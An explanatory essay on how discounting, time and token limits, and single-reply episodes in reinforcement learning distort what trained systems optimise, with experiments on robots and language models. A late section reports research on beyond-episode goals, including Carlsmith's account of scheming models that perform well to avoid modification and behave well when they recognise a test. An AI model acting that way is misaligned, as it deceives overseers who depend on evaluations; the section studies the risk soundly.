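Suppose a developer compares two policies for answering maths problems, called Careful and Quick. Careful is always right, while Quick is right 90% of the time and uses 1,000 fewer tokens. A correct answer earns 1 point at the end, and the developer discounts once per token. The tokens that both policies use reduce both scores by the same factor, so of all the tokens, only Careful's extra 1,000 change the relative scores.

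At $\gamma = 0.9999$, Careful scores $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$ and Quick scores 0.9, so training favours Careful. At $\gamma = 0.9998$, Careful scores 0.819, so training favours Quick. The two scores are equal at about $\gamma = 0.999895$.

The effective horizons in this example are 10,000 and 5,000 tokens, both far longer than the delay. An effective horizon that comfortably covers the task therefore does not guarantee that the objective ranks policies as the deployer would. At $\gamma = 0.9998$, taking an extra 1,000 tokens reduces the discounted value of a success by 18%, even if the deployer would happily wait for the right answer.

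### Tasks that never end

The example has a clear end, and its undiscounted score is well defined. Discounting has a deeper problem in continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre or managing a warehouse. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that the usual formulation does not determine which policy is best.

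By the textbook definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value from any situation. If a policy can be a table with a separate entry for every situation, an optimal one always exists. Real systems use neural networks, which cannot represent every possible policy. Suppose a warehouse controller can represent only two reordering rules. Rule A has a value of 10 when the shelves are full and 4 when they are empty, while rule B has values of 8 and 7. Each rule is better in one situation, so neither is optimal by this definition.

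The obvious repair is to average over situations, but the average needs weights. Weighting by where the system starts favours the early part of its life, and in a continuing task the system may never see those situations again. Weighting by how often the policy visits each situation seems fairer, but then $\gamma$ has no effect on the ranking. If the system is in a situation drawn from its own long-run behaviour, its expected reward at this step and at every later one is the same number, $\bar r$, the average reward per step. Its discounted value is therefore

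$$\bar r + \gamma \bar r + \gamma^2 \bar r + \dots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

and the policy with the highest $\bar r$ wins whatever $\gamma$ is.

Common algorithms instead pick whichever action has the higher discounted value from the current situation, so $\gamma$ strongly affects their choices. Naik and colleagues give the example of a repeated choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. On any one visit, the delayed reward is worth $2\gamma^5$, which is more than 1 only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.87.

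Raising $\gamma$ far enough would solve this. In a finite environment, there is always a Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every discount factor from some critical value up to 1. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance, and many algorithms become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Naik and colleagues prefer to maximise the average reward directly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for goals written in formal logic, and it outperformed methods based on discounting in continuing tasks on their benchmarks. Their convergence proofs assume, roughly, that no mistake permanently cuts the system off from the situations that matter, an assumption that erasing a disk with no backup would break.

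Average reward is also no use for tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if rewards stop when the task is over, the long-run average is zero for every policy.

For language models, the natural alternative to discounting is therefore the plain sum. Naik's objection also mostly doesn't apply to them, because the developer sets the weights by choosing the prompts that start each episode. The remaining problem is the one in the maths example, where the objective is well defined but ranks the wrong policy first.

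### What the usual algorithms optimise

It can be hard to tell from a system's settings how much it discounts. Many reinforcement learning systems are actor–critic systems, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from each situation. If the objective is discounted, the correct update for the action at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\gamma^t \, q^\gamma(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

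where $q^\gamma$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. Practitioners usually keep the discount inside $q^\gamma$ but leave out the factor $\gamma^t$, as Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

Engineers have a practical reason to leave out the factor $\gamma^t$, which gives later actions less weight in training. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, describe the standard setting for simulated robots, where $\gamma$ is 0.99 but engineers judge the robot on its total reward over 1,000 steps. With the factor included, the action at step 500 would get less than 1% of the weight of the first action, and the robot would learn almost nothing about the second half of the episode. Without it, every action counts equally, although each one still gets credit mainly for rewards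 in the next hundred steps or so. Tang and colleagues report that simply raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 rarely works well.

Because this update is a hybrid, a developer who sets $\gamma = 0.99$ is maximising neither the 0.99-discounted return nor the undiscounted one. Zhang and colleagues describe what the update does optimise as an open problem.

### When a lower γ gives a better undiscounted score

Training on a mismatched objective can work better than training on the matching one. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor–critic algorithm, and scored them on undiscounted return. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, with 30 runs of each configuration. The best discount was always below 1, and a discount of 1 usually lowered the robots' scores, even though it exactly matches how they were scored.

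Lower noise explains part of this. To test whether it explains all of it, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should make its training targets less noisy. Without discounting, the extra data substantially lowered performance in four of six tasks. They take this as a sign that the critic generalises less well to unfamiliar situations when it must predict further ahead.

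*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) reports both a benefit and a drawback of discounting in the same three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot must visit 15 zones within 2,000 steps. The second is a harder version in which each zone has its own deadline, and missing any deadline ends the episode. In the third, the robot must make six zones the same colour. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 improved ordinary PPO's undiscounted scores on all three tasks. The variance of the undiscounted return grew sharply with episode length, which made the critic's estimates unreliable.

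They then changed the critic so that it predicted the spread of possible returns as well as the average, and learned more cautiously where the spread was wide. This made training at $\gamma = 1$ much more stable. On the task with deadlines, the undiscounted version now beat ordinary PPO at $\gamma = 0.99$. The same change did not help at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the new critic alone does not explain the improvement.

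The discounted and undiscounted policies behaved differently, as the mathematics predicts. In one difficult layout, two zones were about to expire. The undiscounted policies went straight to them, while the discounted ones went to the nearest zone first and usually failed soon afterwards.

Li and colleagues scored the trained systems under both discount factors. The table gives average returns on the task with deadlines. The last system adds a planner that chooses the next zone. Li and colleagues designed this planner by hand for these tasks.

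| System | Scored with γ = 0.99 | Scored with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained with γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| PPO with the new critic, trained with γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Planner trained with γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

Ordinary PPO ranked first under the discounted score but last under the undiscounted one. On the colour task, the planner beat PPO under both scores, so discounting was not the only reason PPO did worse there.

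These results make sense together if $\gamma$ both defines what counts as a good policy and affects how easily the algorithm can find one. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the objective a worse match for what deployers value, but easier to optimize. Whether the resulting policy is better depends on how much the task rewards foresight and how well the algorithm performs without discounting.

The Atari game Skiing is a well-known example of discounting working badly. The player steers through gates, and the game adds the time penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. For years, algorithms that did very well on most other Atari games did poorly on Skiing. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It used longer horizons than its predecessor and learned which discount factor to use in each game. It also made several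 other changes, so its success on Skiing is only partial evidence that discounting caused the earlier poor results.

Deployers often care most about penalties that arrive late, but discounting can make these count for very little. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 that arrives 500 steps later counts for only 0.66, less than a reward of 1 for finishing the current step.

### Language models and the other decay parameter

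Other reinforcement learning on language models commonly keeps the $\gamma = 1$ of standard RLHF, which Yang and colleagues justify by the finite length of responses. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) add in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that later tokens must not be discounted when only the finished response can be right or wrong.

Dropping the discount undermines the classical argument that a policy update will improve the objective. That argument holds only if the new policy stays within a certain distance of the old one. In Li and Tsu's version, the distance is $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, which is about 0.0013 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and zero at $\gamma = 1$, so the theory, taken literally, allows no update without a discount. In practice, developers limit the size of each update with a setting they tune by hand.

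PPO has another parameter, $\lambda$, that can act like a discount even when $\gamma = 1$. It controls how PPO estimates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic expected:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $\delta$ is the critic's prediction error at one step, equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the critic's value for the old one. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error at the final token is weighted by 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier and by almost zero for a token 1,000 places earlier.

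The decay from $\lambda < 1$ does no harm if the critic is accurate, because the critic's estimate drops as soon as the reasoning goes wrong and the learning signal appears close to the mistake. If the critic is poor, the signal appears only at the end and fades before it reaches the tokens responsible. Yuan and others at ByteDance reported in 2025 that PPO collapsed when they trained models on long chains of reasoning. They blamed this decay together with a badly initialised critic, so they trained the critic in advance and used $\lambda = 1$ for its targets. Unlike $\gamma$, $\lambda$ does not change the stated objective, so the collapse was a failure of the optimiser and not a mismatch.

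### ProCredit and the length tax

The most direct test of $\gamma$ in language models comes from agents, which work through a task over many turns, each consisting of generated text and a tool call. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. A typical request is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off all other alarms. Automatic tests then check whether the apps end up in the right state.

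ProCredit is a method for giving credit to individual turns. It reruns the tests after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of tests passed. If $R$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, $r_u$ is the progress reward at turn $u$, and $T$ is the last turn, the credit for turn $t$ comes from

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R + \sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{u-t} r_u$$

The method subtracts the average of this quantity over all turns in all attempts at the same task. It then adds a second term that compares the total scores of attempts, as in GRPO. Only the credit for turns is discounted by $\gamma$.

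Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and with $\gamma = 1$. They trained each configuration three times. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 66.3 ± 1.3 |
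| 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 72.8 ± 1.0 |
| 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

At the two larger sizes, discounting left the models worse than plain GRPO, which gives no credit for progress. The difference at 4B is small given only three runs. A rival method, GiGPO, showed a similar pattern. Removing its discount made no real difference at 4B but produced gains of 5.5 points at 9B and 17.4 at 35B.

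Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call a length tax. The term $\gamma^{T-t}R$ shrinks as the number of turns $T$ grows, regardless of what the extra turns are for. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the first turn of a successful 15-turn attempt receives 0.49 in credit for the final success, compared with 0.23 in a successful 30-turn attempt. Adding a turn that changes nothing reduces the credit every earlier turn receives from later rewards by 5%.

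Discounting favored shorter attempts in the training data. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the term comparing whole attempts was zero, so only the credit for individual turns could distinguish them. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92–94% of such groups. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with $\gamma = 1$ reduced this to 5–16%. After training, the 4B and 9B models trained with discounting took 9% and 20% fewer turns, respectively, than the GRPO models.

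Discounting often removed turns that the models needed. For the 9B model, it reduced the average number of turns on hard tasks from 31 to 24, and the success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. On medium tasks, success fell from 78.7% to 64.8%. The 4B model's losses were also mainly on medium and hard tasks, at 4.8 points on medium tasks and 2.3 on hard ones. The 9B model's success on easy tasks fell too, from 95.2% to 88.6%, so the loss of steps that hard tasks need does not explain the whole decline. Ma and colleagues give no breakdown by difficulty for the 35B model, which lost the most.

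Another experiment suggests that rewarding shorter successes is only part of the problem. It applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded. Completion was then 73.6% at 9B and 74.3% at 35B, which accounts for roughly a third to a half of the full drop in completion. The rest came from discounting groups that contained failures.

This is a fairly clean controlled training result, because the model, tasks and tests stayed the same while $\gamma$ changed, and success meant completing tasks the models had not trained on. But with $\gamma = 0.95$ the two parts of the update push towards different objectives, so the experiment does not test a purely discounted objective. At the two larger sizes, results also varied much more between runs with discounting, so some of the drop in performance may come from less stable training, which would be the opposite of what happened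 with the simulated robots.

### Discounting to make reasoning shorter

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the length tax. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, and they used a discount to remove the part of it that did not help. A response with $K$ reasoning tokens received

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

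so the discount applied to the reward for a correct answer and not to the reward for laying it out properly.

Their theory explains when this should be safe. Let $p$ be a policy's probability of success and $L$ the average length of its successful responses. For $\gamma$ close to 1, a Taylor expansion gives the discounted objective as approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big[\,1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\,\big]$$

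As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the second term shrinks towards zero, while any difference in $p$ keeps its full size. Accuracy therefore decides the ranking, and length only breaks ties. For language models, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a critical value of $\gamma$ below 1 exists whenever the set of possible policies is finite. For Careful and Quick it was 0.999895. The proof is less helpful for choosing a value in practice. The general bound depends on the number of possible situations, which is so large for text that the bound puts the safe values of $\gamma$ too close to 1 to be useful. The approximation's error can also grow with the square of the length limit. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound on that error falls below 0.01 only when $\gamma$ is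 above about 0.99993.

They therefore searched for a value for each model, choosing the one that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average response from Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 to 170 tokens, and accuracy was 91.1% both with and without discounting. On the harder MATH problems, its responses fell from 491 to 385 tokens and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%. Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, used about a third fewer tokens on Olympiad problems, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Its accuracy rose by 5 points on AIME 2025, but that competition has only 30 problems.

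Because the selection rule requires equal accuracy in training, the main finding is the test results, which support the claim that these models were producing unnecessary reasoning. Lowering $\gamma$ further on a smaller model kept shortening responses and eventually reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts.

Discounting every token, including those in the final answer, lowered GSM8K scores by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Some responses lacked the formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, and others were missing zeros at the end of long numbers.

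### Tokens, turns and the size of the discount

ProCredit discounted by turn and Ayoub and colleagues discounted by token, so their values of $\gamma$ can't be compared directly. If a turn is 200 tokens long, a discount of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.99974 per token. How much this discount matters depends on the reward at stake over the whole episode, even though the per-token value is close to 1.

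At that rate, cutting a response from 491 to 385 tokens increases the discounted reward for a success by just under 3%, so a policy that lost more than 3% of its successes by writing less would score lower. Cutting an agent's work from 31 turns to 24 increases the discounted reward by 43%. A policy that made this cut could fail three in ten of the tasks it used to complete, and its opening turn would still receive the same average credit for final success.

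The steps also differed in whether they could be skipped. A chain of reasoning about a school maths problem often contains repetition that a model can drop without losing the answer, but an agent that has to change three alarms cannot skip one. In Ayoub and colleagues' theory, the critical value of $\gamma$ is closer to 1 when extra length adds only a little accuracy, and a deployer with a mix of tasks needs a value that is safe for the most demanding one.

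The results are compatible because the two teams chose $\gamma$ differently. Ayoub and colleagues adjusted it until accuracy held up, which kept it in the range where length only breaks ties. The ProCredit experiments used GiGPO's default of 0.95, which is probably well outside that range. Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1, so their experiments leave open whether 0.99 or 0.999 per turn would have removed wasted turns without lowering the task success rate.

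A deployer that pays for computing time may want to penalize length, and could do this by subtracting a fixed amount for every token instead of discounting. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty of this kind as equivalent to discounting, but the two differ when an attempt fails. A discount removes a share of the reward, and a failed attempt has no reward to reduce. Under their formula, 10,000 tokens of reasoning that end in a wrong answer therefore incur no penalty, even though the deployer still has to pay for them.

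## Episodes ended by time and length limits

A time limit removes all rewards after the cutoff instead of shrinking them gradually, as a discount factor does. Engineers set limits because some tasks never finish, because frequent restarts let a system practise in more varied situations, and to save resources. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built 303 standard game tasks for training language models and capped every episode at 512 steps, partly to limit the resources needed for each training example.

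A time or length limit causes a mismatch when it exists only in training and the learning algorithm treats it as the end of the task. There is no mismatch if the deployer's task also ends at the limit, as a timed exam does.

### Termination and truncation

Termination is a real end to a task, such as a robot falling over. Truncation is a cut-off that engineers impose while the task could have continued. The difference matters to any algorithm that learns the value of a situation from the value of the next one. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target $y$:

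$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of $s'$. Using this estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping.

A controller might be able to run a pump in two ways. Running it steadily earns 1 point per step indefinitely. Running it at full speed earns 10 points once and destroys the pump. With $\gamma = 0.99$, steady running has a discounted total of 100 points, so the controller should run the pump steadily.

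Now suppose engineers restart the simulation every 10 steps, and the controller can't see a clock. If the algorithm treats each restart as a termination, nine in ten of its targets for steady running are $1 + 0.99v$ and the tenth is 1. The estimate settles where $v = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.99v$, which is about 9.2, so destroying the pump for 10 points looks better than keeping it. If the algorithm bootstraps at the restart instead, all ten targets are $1 + 0.99v$ and the estimate returns to 100.

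Giving the controller a clock would not protect the pump, because the controller would learn accurate values for a task that lasts 10 steps. The best plan in that task is to run steadily for nine steps and destroy the pump on the tenth.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that how to treat a time limit depends on its purpose. If the limit is part of the task, the system should be able to see how much time is left. If the limit only helps with training, the algorithm should bootstrap at the cut-off.

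One experiment used a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. The agent lost 1 point for each move and none for staying put, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that could see how much time was left went to the nearest goal if it could arrive in time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three-step episodes. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off always went for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy with no limit. The standard agent had neither feature, and its policy was wrong for both tasks. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

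### Robots that fall over after the finish

Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO, including Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When Hopper was given the remaining time in a 300-step episode, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". The jump gains distance, and the episode ends before the fall that would follow can affect the reward. This behaviour scores well under the training objective but is useless to anyone who wants a robot that keeps moving.

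With bootstrapping at the cut-off, a robot called Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Bootstrapping also clearly beat standard PPO when Hopper and Walker, a two-legged robot, trained on 300-step episodes and were tested for up to a million steps. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapped system reached far more targets than the standard one.

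Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. The gains were largest for two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reached the time limit more readily. Reda and colleagues add that researchers often overlook this choice or don't report it, which makes it hard to know what objective a published system maximised.

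Time limits may also help explain why undiscounted training often does badly on simulated robots. In Pardo's tests, PPO without a clock often diverged at $\gamma = 1$, because situations that looked identical led to very different total rewards depending on how much time was left. Adding a clock helped most at high values of $\gamma$. Some of the benefit of a lower $\gamma$ could therefore come from reducing the effect of badly handled time limits.

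OpenAI Gym, the library most researchers used to connect algorithms to simulated tasks, made this mistake easy because it did not clearly separate the two ways an episode can stop. Its successor reports termination and truncation as different signals, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium*. They give the example of a racing car that is about to crash just after the finish line. If the race ends at the line, the crash will never happen and the car has driven well. But if only the simulation stops there, the car should learn to drive as though the race continued, a little slower and more safely.

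Bootstrapping can replace the missing rewards only if the value estimate is reliable. Hopper's state at step 300 closely resembles its state at step 50, and the training data includes plenty of what follows step 50. Bootstrapping cannot do the same for the support assistant, because none of the assistant's training data covers the 30 days after a conversation.

### Responses that reach the token cap

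A language model normally ends a response by producing a special end token (termination). If it reaches the maximum length first, the software cuts the response off (truncation). GRPO has no critic to estimate the value of the unfinished response. The automatic checker finds no final answer and gives no credit, even if the reasoning was sound and only a few lines from the end.

In *DAPO* (2025), a team led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University describes this as noise in the reward. Correct answers earned 1 point and everything else −1, so a model could lose points for good reasoning that was merely long. The team's first remedy, overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the update. The second is a soft penalty that begins before the cap. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, it adds

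$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

to the reward for correctness. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 0.5 instead of 1.

The team added its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems.

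| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dropping prompts that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The two changes to length handling account for 9 of the 20 points gained. The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because each gain depends on the techniques already in place and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

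Filtering also introduces its own distortion. A wrong answer makes the tokens that led to it less likely, while a response that runs out of space has no effect on the update. With filtering alone, running out of space on a hard problem is therefore penalized less than answering wrongly. The soft penalty counteracts this by restoring a penalty for very long responses.

Lower caps reduce computation but cut off more responses. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small maths model with a cap of 3,072 tokens because they had limited computing power. Early in training, about a tenth of responses hit the cap, but that share fell quickly and stayed low. They acknowledge that the cap may have created an implicit pressure against long responses. The falling share could mean that the model dropped unnecessary text, or that it stopped producing arguments that needed more tokens. The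 final tests allowed 8,192 tokens, but training had already favoured answers that fitted into 3,072. Without a second training run at a higher cap, it is unclear how much the lower cap hurt performance, if at all.

Shorter reasoning is sometimes more accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) varied the strength of several length penalties under a cap of 16,000 tokens. Fewer than 10% of responses initially exceeded the cap. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the unpenalised version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

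Nohara and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the answer each model gave most often across many attempts. It kept rising as responses grew longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts had levelled off or fallen, but individual attempts also differed from the most common answer more often. A deployer that asks once should therefore prefer a stronger length penalty than one that asks many times and takes a majority vote.

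Developers can save some computing without changing the objective. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) let the model finish each response and score it in full, then draw a random cut-off for each response and calculate the update from only the tokens before it. A token with a 50% chance of inclusion counts double when it is included, so the average update is the same as if every token had been used. Individual updates are noisier, and the method saves no computing on generating the responses.

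### When the budget in use differs from the budget in training

Agents work under limits on turns as well as tokens, and to save time or money, a deployer may set a tighter limit than the developer did. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training models with GRPO at a fixed maximum number of turns, then testing them with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that number.

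The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of eight attempts, for each of the two extremes. The tasks involve crossing an icy grid, writing code, calling software tools and querying databases. "Base" is the model before reinforcement learning, and "mixed" is a version trained with varying limits.

| Task (full budget) | Base, 25% | GRPO, 25% | Mixed, 25% | Base, 100% | GRPO, 100% | Mixed, 100% |
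|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL (24 turns) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the base model on all four tasks when given the full budget or half of it. When given a quarter, it did worse on all four, although the difference was small except on DeepCoder-MT. The prompt included the total number of turns and the number left, so a lack of this information does not explain the result.

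A better explanation is that training improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes more than its ability to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues put the base model and a trained Qwen3-4B in the same situations and compared the quality of their next actions. The trained model did better in 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When they inserted a wrong action just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

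The objective rewards success on turn 10 as much as success on turn 3, so an agent can make early mistakes and recover without losing reward. The ability to recover helps when the agent has many turns, but it does little for a deployer whose agent can delete a database on its first attempt.

Discounting would reward early success, but the ProCredit experiments showed that it can also remove turns an agent needs. Zhu and colleagues instead varied the limit with a method called BudgetMix. For each group of attempts, it draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum, gives the model that limit, and gives no reward for unfinished work. Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat training at a fixed limit by an average of 7.5 points when agents were allowed a quarter of the maximum turns and 5.3 points when they were allowed half, and on average it did no worse at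 the maximum.

Only the limit differed between BudgetMix and ordinary training, so it clearly caused the gap in scores. However, the models are small, and the score counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts works. A deployer that runs its agent once per task could see a different gap.

### Goals that extend beyond the episode

Training on short episodes does not guarantee that a model will have only short-term goals. A training objective that stops at step $T$ contains no term for anything later, so it penalises a policy that gives up reward before $T$ for a later benefit. But two policies that behave identically up to $T$ receive the same return, even if one of them would go to great lengths for something that happens afterwards.

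A trained system may act to improve its performance beyond the stated end of an episode. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning about its users, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive "present" if such behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the learning algorithm would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the trained system acts on it. A recommender that trains only on immediate clicks has an incentive to change its audience, but the training method may keep it hidden.

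Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next step's reward by a full point. They set $\gamma = 0$, so only the current reward counted and the learner should always defect. A simple policy gradient algorithm defected almost every time.

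They then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner still had $\gamma = 0$. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −½, so the copying spread cooperation despite each learner's own updates favouring defection.

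Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes cooperated without an outer loop of this kind. In three of five runs with $\gamma = 0$ and no population, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly experienced defection straight after defection, for a reward of −½, and cooperation straight after cooperation, for a reward of 0. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, even though defecting always gives a higher reward in the current step.

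The same team built a toy news recommender in which showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests further and changed the mix of users faster. The simulation included these effects by design, so the experiment shows that this tuning method can strengthen them but does not show that real recommenders behave this way. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely removed the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the recommender.

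Ordinary product development can contain a similar outer loop. If the support company trains on single conversations but keeps whichever version has the fewest repeat visits a month later, it is selecting on results over a month, which would help it avoid repairs that do not last. A company that kept the version with the most returning users could favour one that makes people dependent on it. Choosing among a few versions is much weaker selection than repeated copying in a large population, and Krueger and colleagues did not test selection that weak.

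*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is the unit a developer would naturally pick out, such as one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pressures the model to achieve results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the intuitive episode was a single step, but population-based training made the incentivised episode longer.

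A beyond-episode goal, in Carlsmith's sense, concerns what happens after even the incentivised episode has ended. Carlsmith considers two ways a model could acquire one. It might be a by-product of learning the task. For instance, training on programming could produce a general goal of having software work, with no time limit. Alternatively, training could strengthen a long-term goal because it raises the score. A model that wants power later has a reason to perform well now if good performance gets it deployed unchanged. Carlsmith calls this behaviour scheming. Seeking reward within the episode for its own sake is different, but it can produce the same high scores.

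One objection is that a long-term goal is a roundabout way to earn reward. A model that wants to do the current task well does not have to work out each time why doing so would help it later. Developers can also search for situations where a model gives up reward now for something later, and train against that behaviour. This adversarial training should work on a model that reveals its long-term goal, but it is less dependable against one that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

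The experimental evidence supports less than Carlsmith argues. Krueger's learners acted on effects beyond their intended horizon, but only because the training process rewarded or misjudged those effects. The o3 tests of reward-seeking could not distinguish a model aiming for immediate reward from one aiming for something later. To do so, an experimenter would have to offer a model a later benefit in exchange for less reward within the incentivised episode. Acceptance would be evidence of a goal beyond the episode, but refusal would be little evidence against one, because a scheming model that identified the offer as a possible test would also refuse.

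## Rewarding one reply at a time

Time and token limits cut long episodes short, but in standard RLHF an episode is only a single reply. If the reply leads the customer to break something the next day, or to stop checking the assistant's advice, those consequences don't affect the return, whatever the discount factor.

Developers train this way largely because training on whole conversations requires someone to answer the model after every turn. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that real users are generally unavailable during training and that faithful simulated users are hard to build. Most RLHF software therefore handles single replies.

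Putting earlier turns in the prompt does not change this. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates fixed transcripts from interactive tasks, where the model's reply affects what it reads next. A support assistant trained on fixed transcripts can learn to use a customer's answer to a question, but it gets no reward for having asked the question.

### A guess against a question

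Suppose a customer tells the support assistant that a laptop has lost its wireless connection, and the problem has two equally common causes. The assistant can guess one cause and give clear instructions for fixing it, or it can ask which lights are on. Assume the raters know the true cause and never make a mistake.

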